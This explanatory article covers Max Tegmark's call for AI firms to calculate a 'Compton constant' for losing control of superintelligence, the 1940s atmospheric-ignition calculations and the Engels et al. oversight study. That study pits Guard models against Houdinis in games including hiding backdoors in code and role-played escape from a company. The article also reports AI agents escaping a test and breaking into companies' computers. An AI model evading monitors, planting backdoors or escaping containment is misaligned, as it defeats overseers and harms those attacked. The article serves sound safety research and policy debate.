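# The Compton constant: the demand that AI developers calculate the probability of losing control of AGI

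## What the proposal asks developers to calculate

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported on 10 May that the physicist Max Tegmark had asked companies trying to build superintelligent AI to calculate the probability that humans will lose control of it. He called this probability the Compton constant, after the American physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark told the newspaper that it was not enough for companies to say they felt good about their systems: "They have to calculate the percentage."

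Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he works on physics and AI. He also co-founded and leads, as president, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for the safe development of AI. In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the institute published an open letter calling for a pause in building powerful AI systems. More than 33,000 people signed it, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, an early backer of the institute. Tegmark hopes that an agreed figure for the Compton constant would create the political will for international safety rules.

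The name comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper that Tegmark wrote with three of his MIT students and first released in April 2025. The researchers had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games, and used the results to estimate how often such supervision would succeed. The October 2025 revision mentions the Compton constant only at the end, among the suggestions for future work. The demand in the newspaper was therefore much bolder than the research behind it, which the researchers describe as a small first step.

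In comments on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, Tegmark also wrote that it would be "crazy to launch AGI without quantitative risk bounds" when society insists on such bounds for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors, which are much less dangerous. He put the burden of proof on the companies, as in aviation and medicine. Engels and colleagues start from the same comparison. They cite American limits of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for the fatality rate of civilian aircraft and 1 in 10,000 per year for the frequency of core damage in reactors.

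A bound is a guarantee that the risk is no higher than some level, which a percentage alone does not provide. A company could carefully calculate a best estimate of 20% and still be unable to rule out a true risk of 50%.

### AGI, superintelligence and oversight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, Tegmark set a slightly higher standard, describing AGI as AI that can do everything as well as a well-educated human. He said nobody had built it yet. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that exceeds humans across all cognitive work.

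Tegmark argues that AGI leads quickly to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. Once AI is better than a company's own researchers at making AI, each model can build its successor with little human work, and the successor is even better at building the next one. This is why he moves easily between discussing the race to AGI and the danger of superintelligence. Someone who expects a long gap between the two would want to treat them separately.

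Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain that ability. If a system escapes its restrictions but engineers switch it off a few days later, humans have not lost control of it in this sense.

People cannot easily check the work of a system much cleverer than they are. Scalable oversight methods deal with this problem by having weaker but trusted overseers supervise stronger AI systems. Engels and colleagues focus on nested scalable oversight, in which a model that people already trust supervises a somewhat stronger one. If the supervision works, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises a stronger one still. This continues up to the superintelligence, and the supervision has to work at every step.

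### One name, several probabilities

Engels and colleagues write the Compton constant as p<sub>c</sub>(ASI) and define it as the risk of failure in one instance of nested scalable oversight. An instance is one run up the chain of overseers, so the constant is one minus the probability that every overseer succeeds. The definition assumes that somebody is building a superintelligence and that its makers supervise it with a chain of models. It covers a single attempt and does not account for how many companies make such attempts or how often.

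In the same passage, the paper also describes the quantity more loosely, as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, and compares it with the opinions of well-known people. According to the paper, Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton thought loss of control likely enough to be the default outcome. It credits Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with an estimate of 10–20%, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun with a negligible one. Probably none of the four was estimating the failure rate of one chain of overseers, especially not Turing, who died in 1954. The comparison makes sense only if the chain is the only safeguard against loss of control and the makers of the superintelligence need to run it only once.

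In The Guardian, Tegmark described the Compton constant as "the probability that we will lose control over it", where "it" is the superintelligence that the companies are building. This definition omits the number of attempts and the particular method of supervision. It covers a system and everything its developer does to contain it, for as long as the system exists. This is probably the most natural probability to ask a company for, since the company knows its own system and safeguards. But the same article gives Tegmark's own result, 90%, as the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is a different event again, because an AI can pose a threat for years without the disaster ever happening.

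Tegmark's wider statements are about how a race between companies or countries will end. In Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (November 2024), he said, without mentioning probabilities, that once AI systems are smarter than humans, "they will take control". On LessWrong he called the race to AGI a suicide race. He was clearest in the July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, answering President Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI is going to win. Tegmark said that if countries and companies race to superintelligence, whoever builds it first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them". He gave no percentage there, but the quantity behind his remark can be stated as the probability that a race to AGI ends with humans losing control of what happens on Earth.

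No company can calculate the probability of losing control of AGI from knowledge of its own system alone. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human's online essay, argues that the outcome depends on the technology, its developers' choices and the state of the world. It also depends on politics. Tegmark expects that the American and Chinese governments would each forbid uncontrollable AGI at home, out of self-interest, if they understood the danger. His prediction about the race therefore assumes that they will not understand it in time.

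These quantities can differ widely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company builds a new superintelligent model every year for ten years and runs one chain of overseers for each, and each chain has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent and any failure is permanent, the chance that the company loses control at some point in the ten years is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

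Now suppose three companies are racing, with an 80% chance that the race produces superintelligence. If it does, all three get there, and each runs ten chains. Because each is hurrying to stay ahead of the other two, the chance of failure per chain doubles to 10%. The chance that at least one of the thirty chains fails is then 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that the race produces superintelligence gives an overall chance of failure of about 77%.

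| Probability that... | Assumptions in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one attempt at oversight fails | superintelligence exists; one chain; no rival to hurry the developer | 5% |
| one company loses control of its superintelligence within ten years | ten chains at 5% each | 40% |
| a race to AGI ends in loss of control | 80% chance that anyone builds superintelligence; thirty hurried chains at 10% each | 77% |

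A developer who announced 5% and a critic who announced 77% could agree on every assumption in the example, even though they would seem to disagree sharply about how dangerous superintelligence is.

The race figure need not be the highest. If governments stepped in and the chance that anyone builds superintelligence fell from 80% to 5%, the probability of losing control through the race would be just under 5%, even though superintelligence would be no easier to control. The ten-year risk also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all of a company's chains share the same hidden flaw, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the ten-year risk could be much nearer to 5% than to 40%. Engels and colleagues propose extending their own estimate to repeated attempts in much the same way, assuming that failure at any one of them would mean permanent loss of control.

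### What a complete answer would have to specify

Even a correctly calculated percentage would be nearly useless without further description, and the developer would first have to say which system the figure is about. "Superintelligence" covers a wide range. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* uses the word for self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in the post that prompted the article that superintelligence "is arriving", and warned of losing control to systems a thousand times smarter than humans. In the model of Engels and colleagues, the chance of successful oversight generally falls as the gap in ability widens. A system slightly better than the best humans and a system a thousand times better would have different Compton constants, possibly very different ones.

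The figure would also apply only to a particular set of safeguards. Engels and colleagues leave open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world, because the answer depends on measurements of the methods developers plan to use. A developer would presumably have other defences besides a chain of overseers, such as isolated computers, limits on what the model can do without permission, and staff who can cut the power. These make loss of control less likely than failed oversight if they hold when the overseers fail, but they add very little if a clever enough system can get past all of them with the same trick. Somebody would have to estimate which of these is the case, and couldn't do so from the probability that a chain of overseers fails.

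The probability also depends on the period it covers. Limits for aircraft and reactors are set per flight hour or per year, but Engels and colleagues' definition is per attempt, which can't be converted into a risk per year without knowing how often attempts occur. Periods also get misreported. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. This was a personal estimate, not a company's calculation, but he specified an outcome and a period, which many people don't. The summary at the top of the article has "this decade" instead of "the next decade", which shortens the period from ten years to less than five.

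Hubinger considered extinction, which is not the same as loss of control. Tegmark compares losing control to a zoo, where the smarter species is in charge and the other animals are caged but alive. A company that calculated only the risk of extinction would leave out every future in which humans survive but no longer decide anything.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is harder to classify under the definition. During what was supposed to be a controlled test, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by acting on their own) got onto the open internet and broke into the computers of several companies, including Hugging Face, another AI company. One of the games that Engels and colleagues use simulates an AI's attempt to escape from its developer, and they count a successful escape as a defeat for the overseer. By that rule, the incident was a failure of oversight. But OpenAI moved to contain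 the agents once it knew, so the escape was not a permanent loss of control. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the incident had done no enormous harm, and he treated it as an early warning. OpenAI was also running the agents internally, so a developer who calculated only the risk after a product's release would have missed this risk.

Tegmark does not always use the phrase consistently. In an interview with the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, which Newsbomb reported in Greek as *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* ("Artificial intelligence is already out of control"), he said that the loss of control had already happened. He meant that the companies are in a competition none of them can stop alone. The open letter of 2023 had likewise described an "out-of-control race". This is a reasonable description of an industry, but it leaves the companies nothing to calculate, because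 the probability of losing control in this sense is already 100%.

"Constant" is a loose name, because the Compton constant changes with the system, the safeguards and how rushed the work is, unlike a physical constant such as the speed of light. The physicists of the 1940s had an easier question in this respect, because no policy could change how hot air behaves. Engels and colleagues do not treat the Compton constant as fixed. They spend much of their paper looking for the number of oversight steps that makes failure least likely, and they add that wise policy and good design may greatly reduce how often the risk recurs. A developer's figure would describe a particular plan, and the developer would have to recalculate it after adding a safeguard.

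## The atmospheric ignition calculation and Compton's number

In 1942 about eight physicists gathered at the University of California, Berkeley, to study whether an atomic bomb was possible. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller, one of the physicists, was already thinking about a more powerful weapon based on fusion, in which light nuclei join together. Fusion needs enormous heat to start, so a fission bomb would ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller then asked whether the same heat could ignite the atmosphere.

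Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into oxygen and carbon and release a great deal of energy. If this energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, recalled in a 1991 interview that the suggestion "caused great excitement". Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

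J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to break off the meetings. *What Is the Risk of the Impossible?* (Kammen, Shlyakhter and Wilson, 1994) quotes a 1968 account in which nobody in the room could refute Teller's figures. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Compton, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, directed the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. By his own later account, he thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The two men decided to continue work on the bomb while the physicists calculated the danger. The science magazine Nautilus dates this visit to July 1943, but both Bethe and the 1994 paper connect it with the Berkeley meetings of 1942, which seems more likely.

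While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he said that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute" and that Teller's calculation contained unjustified assumptions. Bethe quickly convinced Teller, and convinced Oppenheimer after his return from seeing Compton in Michigan, so the real alarm may have lasted little longer than that trip.

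Teller nevertheless had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. Bethe considered Konopinski's calculations much better than his own. By the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, the subject had become a joke. Enrico Fermi, another of the project's leading physicists, offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, and Bethe thought a few people accepted. Bethe had helped design the part that started the chain reaction, so his own worry that morning, he said, was that the bomb wouldn't go off.

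Bethe may have remembered more certainty than there was. In a comment printed in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, the nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the question by 1991 and played down the concerns of 1945. Bethe did become firmer over the years. Soon after the war, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea with atomic bombs seemed "extremely unlikely", but he later called it impossible. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making it sound safe by comparison. Still, neither man's words suggest that the physicists at Trinity thought the test put the planet at serious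 risk.

### How the physicists compared heating with cooling

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so the physicists at the test must have relied on earlier versions of the calculation. They also considered hydrogen bombs in the report, though nobody had built one yet.

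The three physicists imagined that a bomb had already heated some of the air to a very high temperature, and asked whether fusion would then add energy to this air faster than the air lost it. If so, the hot region could keep burning and ignite the air around it. If the air lost energy faster than fusion added it at every temperature, the reaction would die out.

To estimate the gain, they first looked for the most dangerous fuel. Oxygen and the rare gases in air are much more stable than nitrogen and would yield comparatively little energy. They worried most about a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which they estimated releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Chemical burning releases only a few electronvolts per atom.

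The rate of heating then depends on how often such reactions happen. For each nitrogen nucleus, it is

G = ½ N ⟨σv⟩ Q

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>), v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy released per reaction. The symbol σ is the cross section, the effective target area one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets indicate an average over the speeds found at a given temperature, and the factor of ½ avoids counting each pair of nuclei twice.

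Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. This gave a cross section of about 2 barns (1 barn is 10<sup>−24</sup> square centimetres). With this value, the heating rate is about 420,000 × √T MeV per second for each nucleus, where T is the temperature expressed as an energy in MeV (1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees). At 10 MeV, each nucleus would contribute about 1.3 million MeV per second.

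This overstates the heating at lower temperatures, because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. Two nitrogen nuclei need roughly 8.5 MeV of energy to overcome the repulsion. With less, they can still fuse by quantum tunnelling, in which particles occasionally pass through a barrier they lack the energy to get over, but this becomes extremely rare as the energy falls. The report therefore includes a second set of results that accounts for the barrier.

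The air loses energy through its electrons. At these temperatures the electrons have broken free of their atoms, and the fast nuclei pass energy to them in collisions. When a nucleus deflects an electron, the electron emits radiation called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes and carries energy away. The electrons end up cooler than the nuclei, at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it.

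Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

S = L / G

where L is the rate at which the electrons radiate energy away, again for each nitrogen nucleus. If S is above 1, the air loses more energy than fusion produces, and the reaction dies out. If S fell below 1, the air would keep getting hotter.

At lower temperatures the safety factor is in the thousands, because hardly any nitrogen nuclei get through the barrier. It falls rapidly as the temperature rises and more of them fuse, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, fusion would replace about five-eighths of the energy the air was losing. The physicists called this the only disquieting feature of their results.

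### The assumptions and the remaining doubts

The figure of 1.6 was deliberately pessimistic. The physicists did not know enough about several of the processes, so their policy was "exaggerating the dangers" when in doubt. They assumed that every pair of nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, and that every fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous reaction. They also assumed that this energy stayed where it was produced, and that all of it went to the nuclei before any reached the electrons. They left out several uncertain effects that would have reduced the energy available from a bomb.

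They also considered other fuels. An explosion over the ocean might raise clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen, and hydrogen nuclei can react with nitrogen. But the target area for these reactions could be no more than about 1 barn, half of what they had assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen. The particles produced by one fusion might also set off further reactions in fresh nitrogen. Experiments had already shown that the target areas for neutrons and alpha particles on nitrogen peak at only about an eighth of a barn, far below the 2 barns in the main calculation.

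A bomb would also have to heat a large enough region of air, because in a small hot region the alpha particles from fusion would escape into the cold air before giving up their energy. An alpha particle of the relevant energy travels about 57 metres through air, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a sphere with that radius. To heat it to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission about 1.5 million kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into the air. In practice at most 1% of it would, which raises the requirement to about 150 million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

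Other versions of the problem were less reassuring. If fusion produced carbon and oxygen instead of alpha particles, these nuclei would stop after about 7 metres because they are heavier and more strongly charged. A sphere of that radius contains only about 1/540 as much air, but this reaction also releases less energy, which raises the safety factor. A hydrogen bomb might also heat the air more efficiently, because deuterium nuclei carry little charge and a deuterium explosion therefore loses less of its energy as radiation.

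For bombs large enough to heat the necessary volume, the physicists expected another effect to quench the reaction well before it spread through any large part of the atmosphere. In a big region of hot air, radiation tends to hit electrons on its way out, and on average it takes energy from them, so the air loses energy even faster than by bremsstrahlung alone. This effect is a form of Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton.

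In the report's summary, the physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible, but by the end they were slightly less confident. They wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But they also saw a distant possibility that the atmosphere might burn in a more complicated way than they had considered. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres, they wrote, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the earth and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they thought more work "highly desirable".

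According to Wellerstein's comment, Teller had Gregory Breit's group redo the calculation from first principles in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. The group found better ways to approach parts of the problem but reached essentially the same conclusions.

In December 1975, after a magazine article had revived the fear of atmospheric ignition, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California sent the government a new assessment. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) drew on recent measurements of nitrogen fusion near the Coulomb barrier. At lower energies, the measured cross section fell off as the theory of tunnelling predicted. The laboratory knew of no way to reach even 10% of the required temperature. Nobody had seen signs in stars that nitrogen fuses unusually easily, although stars contain nitrogen and have had billions of years to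 burn it.

Livermore also simulated the explosion with assumptions even more pessimistic than those of 1946. Its physicists made the target area for nitrogen five times larger than the area at which the nuclei touch. The simulated bomb released 375 megatons in a small fraction of a microsecond, over seven times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. Fusion in the air added less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy before stopping. For the sea, they assumed a 500-megaton source and more than 100 times the actual concentration of deuterium, and fusion added 0.006%. Batzel concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the sea could sustain such a reaction.

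### Why the safety factor gives no probability

A safety factor of 1.6 is not enough to calculate the probability of ignition, which also depends on how uncertain the underlying figures are. Suppose an engineer designs a bridge to carry 1.6 times the heaviest load she expects. The bridge is quite safe if she knows the load and the strength of the steel to within 1%, but it may well collapse if either figure could be wrong by a factor of three.

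Konopinski, Marvin and Teller would have needed at least two more estimates, neither of which they gave. The first was the probability that nitrogen fuses more than 1.6 times as readily as they had assumed, since heating is proportional to the cross section. This probability was presumably small, because they had already assumed that every touching pair of nuclei fuses. The second was the probability that they had overlooked some process or made a mistake in their reasoning. This would have been much harder to judge, and their closing remarks show that they had the possibility in mind.

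The figure of 1.6 also applies only at a temperature that no bomb of the time could produce in enough air. Trinity could have ignited the atmosphere only if the physicists had been wrong about both the balance of heating and cooling and, by a factor of about 100 million, the amount of air the bomb could heat. This makes the 1946 argument much more reassuring than its lowest safety factor suggests. The wartime physicists, whom Tegmark holds up as a model for AI companies, left a calculated safety margin but no percentage for the risk.

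### Where three in a million came from

The ignition story was little known outside physics until 8 March 1959, when *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published an article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck about a conversation with Compton on Oppenheimer's visit. In a passage reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton said he would not proceed if calculation proved the chances of vaporising the earth to be "more than approximately three in one million". She added that the calculated figures were "slightly less", and that the project continued.

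In Buck's article, three in a million is the highest risk that Compton would accept. She gives no figure for the calculated risk, saying only that it was slightly below this limit. This is suspicious because the chance of destroying the world could have been almost anything, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it fell just under a limit that Compton had chosen in advance.

There are other reasons to doubt her account. Nautilus points out that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Buck had no scientific training. The 1946 report, which was still secret when she wrote, contains no probability that could correspond to the figure of slightly below three in a million.

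Kammen and colleagues suggest that Compton or Buck may have used "one in a million" as a figure of speech for something that could not happen, and that this somehow became "three in a million". They note that people at the time regarded one in a million as a vanishingly small chance. This is only a guess, but it would explain why no calculation supports the number.

H. C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the number, which might otherwise have been forgotten. In November 1975 he published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other dangers from technology. He warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, citing Buck's three in a million. According to Kammen and colleagues, he also took the 1946 report's call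 for more work to mean that the risk was significant. They regard that call as ordinary scientific caution. Dudley's article prompted Livermore's new calculations.

Bethe replied in the *Bulletin* in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been a probability of slightly less than three in a million. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He agreed with Dudley that there must not be a nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones for avoiding it.

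Bethe was right that physical laws determined how hot air would behave, so a million Trinity tests would not have ignited the atmosphere three times. But physicists could have been mistaken about those laws or how they applied, and someone in 1942 could reasonably have put a probability on that. The probability would have fallen towards zero as they learned more. Bethe's "extremely unlikely" to the Senate committee and his "simply impossible" thirty years later are easier to reconcile if the first expressed how sure he was at the time.

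It is unclear whether Compton knew how the calculations had turned out. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones, so the danger still haunted him when he gave his interview. Kammen and colleagues believe that Compton was familiar with Konopinski's results, and take this as evidence that Buck misunderstood or misquoted him, or that he misspoke. Bethe was remembering events from nearly fifty years earlier, and he placed Compton's interview in about 1947 or 1948, more than ten years too early. Even if Bethe was wrong about what Compton had read, nobody has produced a calculation from which Compton could have taken the figure.

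Later writers have changed both the number and its meaning:

| Figure | As odds | Where it appears | What it is supposed to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| three in one million (3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) | 1 in 333,000 | Buck, 1959 | the highest risk Compton would accept |
| slightly less than three in a million | slightly less than 1 in 333,000 | Dudley, 1975, as Bethe quoted him | the probability of ignition |
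| slightly less than one in three million (3.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>) | slightly less than 1 in 3,000,000 | Horgan; The Guardian, 2025 | the result of Compton's calculation |
| 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1 in 33,000 | Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Compton's estimate, in a story they call apocryphal |

"Three in one million" and "one in three million" sound alike, but the first is nine times larger. Horgan gave the smaller figure in *Scientific American* while describing Buck's article, so he or an intermediate source probably swapped the numbers. He also described it as the result of Compton's calculation, without mentioning a ceiling. The figure in the paper by Engels and colleagues is ten times larger than Buck's, which could be an error in the exponent. It is 90 times larger than the figure in The Guardian's article about the paper.

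## Measuring how oversight changes as AI systems grow more capable

The physicists at Los Alamos could compare heating with cooling because both are rates of energy flow, but nobody has a comparable unit for how well one AI system can supervise another. Engels and colleagues borrowed a method from chess by having models compete against each other and calculating ratings from the results. They call the overseer the Guard and the system that tries to defeat oversight the Houdini. Each game has one winner, so the share of games a Guard wins against a particular Houdini measures how often it successfully oversees that model in that game.

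### Ratings from wins and losses

The Elo system gives each player a number and predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two numbers. For a Guard with rating E<sub>G</sub> and a Houdini with rating E<sub>H</sub>, the probability that the Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and 10<sup>0</sup> is 1, so the Guard wins 50% of the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and p is 1/11, or 9.1%. A Guard 400 points ahead wins 90.9% of the time. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess. Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between ratings.

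Each model plays both roles. For each game, the researchers filled in a table with a row for each Guard and a column for each Houdini, where each cell gives the fraction of matches the Guard won. A full table for 14 models has 196 cells. The researchers then searched for the 28 ratings, two per model, with which the formula best reproduces the table. A model needs two ratings because it may be much better at catching deception than at deceiving, or the reverse.

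This method assumes that a strong Guard is strong against every model. If a Guard were unusually good at catching copies of itself but poor at catching other companies' models, a single rating would not show the difference.

### How skill in a game depends on general ability

The ratings in the table are domain Elos, since each measures skill in one role of one game. To find out how these ratings change as AI improves, Engels and colleagues measured each model's overall ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. This rating is the model's general Elo.

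They expected the relation between the two to have three stages. A model too weak to understand the game does badly even if it improves a little, like a toddler at chess. Once a model understands the game, its domain Elo rises with its general Elo, and the researchers assume for simplicity that it rises in a straight line. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows, and extra intelligence stops helping. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. If g is general Elo, the domain Elo is

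- E<sub>1</sub>, when g is below g<sub>1</sub>
- E<sub>1</sub> + α(g − g<sub>1</sub>), when g is between g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub>
- E<sub>2</sub>, when g is above g<sub>2</sub>

The slope α is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general Elo. Suppose models have a rating of 800 in a game until their general Elo reaches 1150, and the rating then rises with a slope of 2 until general Elo reaches 1300. A model with a general Elo of 1200 would have a rating of 900 in the game, and every model above 1300 would have a rating of 1100. The researchers call this curve a "double ReLU" because it is the difference between two copies of ReLU, a common function in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

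Real models may cover only part of the curve, so the researchers compared four versions: a straight line, a line with a flat stretch at the bottom, a line with a flat stretch at the top, and the full curve. They chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises every extra parameter. Without the penalty, the full curve would always score at least as well as the other three, since it can reproduce their shapes.

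Engels and colleagues tested the idea on Counting-to-21, a game with a known solution. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever the opponent adds, the first player can add enough to make the two moves total five. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs then played each other. Ratings in the game were flat among the weakest models, rose with general Elo, and levelled off among models that had found the best strategy. In their post introducing the paper, Engels and colleagues add that the strongest models did better when they moved first, as the solution predicts. Some models did not fit the curve, especially at the lower end, which may be because Chatbot Arena voters reward things other than intelligence.

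Counting-to-21 was an easy test for the theory because its perfect strategy can be written in a few lines, so performance had to level off somewhere. Nobody knows a perfect strategy for detecting lies, and the steady rise in a rating so far is little help in predicting where it will level off.

### Why the slopes matter

Whether oversight gets easier or harder as AI improves depends on whether the Guard's rating or the Houdini's rises faster with general Elo. Suppose a model with a general Elo of 1200 has the same rating in both roles, and developers always use a Guard whose general Elo is 100 points below the Houdini's. If the Guard's rating rises by one point for each point of general Elo and the Houdini's by half a point, a Guard with a general Elo of 1200 wins 43% of its games and one with 1600 wins 70%. If the rates are swapped, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 36% to 15% over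 the same range.

A Guard that starts with a much higher rating than the Houdini can keep winning for a long time even if the Houdini's rating rises faster.

### The four games

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between 20 February and 20 April 2025, using 14 language models. The weakest was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with a general Elo of 1103, and the strongest was the latest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, with 1377. The rest were other Llama models, several of Google's Gemini and Gemma models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B.

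This range is fairly narrow. By the Elo formula, a 274-point difference means voters would prefer the strongest model's answer to the weakest model's about 83% of the time. When the researchers later estimate how often oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap, they have to extrapolate beyond the range of models they tested.

**Mafia** is a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy, the Mafia member. One model plays the Mafia member and another plays all five villagers. Each night, the Mafia member removes a villager. Each day, the surviving players hold three rounds of discussion and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins if only one villager is left.

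Both ratings rose roughly linearly with general Elo, but the villagers' rose faster, so general ability helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving. The researchers tried only one arrangement of players, and they acknowledge that the slopes might change with several Mafia members, more varied roles or players of different ability. The villagers also know there is a liar among them, which a real overseer might not.

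In **Debate**, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. A judge reads the transcript, but not any article the question is based on, and picks a side. The judge is the Guard and wins by choosing the correct answer, and the debaters are Houdinis. The questions came from four public collections, 20 from each. The main results come from TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

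The judges' rating rose with general Elo, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The flat rating is less reassuring than it looks because one debater always defends the correct answer, so more capable debaters also make a better case for the truth. The experiment did not measure how well a persuasive model could mislead a judge if nobody contradicted it. The pattern was less clear on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, where both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

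In **Backdoor Code**, one model (the Houdini) hides a fault in a computer program, and another (the Guard) reviews the program and decides whether someone has tampered with it. The Guards started with higher ratings, but their ratings barely rose as general ability increased, while the Houdinis' ratings rose much more. If these trends continued, the Houdinis would eventually overtake the Guards.

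However, this slope partly reflects ordinary programming skill. A Houdini lost automatically if its altered program did not work as required, and stronger models failed this way less often. When the program worked, stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to avoid detection. The researchers also admit that the faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

**Wargames** is a role-playing game in which one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the monitor trying to contain it, and a third narrates and decides who won. The researchers ran 50 games for each pair of models. The monitor's rating rose with general Elo, while the escaping AI's stayed mostly constant. In their April 2025 post, they had described both ratings as rising, though the escaping AI's rose more slowly and fitted the line less well. The monitors' improvement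 therefore seems to be the firmer result. The game's main limitation is that the models only describe an escape, which is very different from carrying one out.

General ability therefore helped the Guard more than its opponent in three of the four games. Engels and colleagues recommend methods of oversight in which the Guard both starts ahead and gains more from general ability. Developers cannot always follow this advice. For example, a company that uses AI to write software has to check that software for hidden faults, even if greater ability helps the Guard very little at this task.

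### What the scores measure

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like. A model can gain votes by being friendly or formatting its answers well, neither of which makes it better at finding a liar. Random errors in the general ratings would make every slope look flatter than it is. Comparing the Guard and Houdini slopes within one game is safer, since both use the same general ratings.

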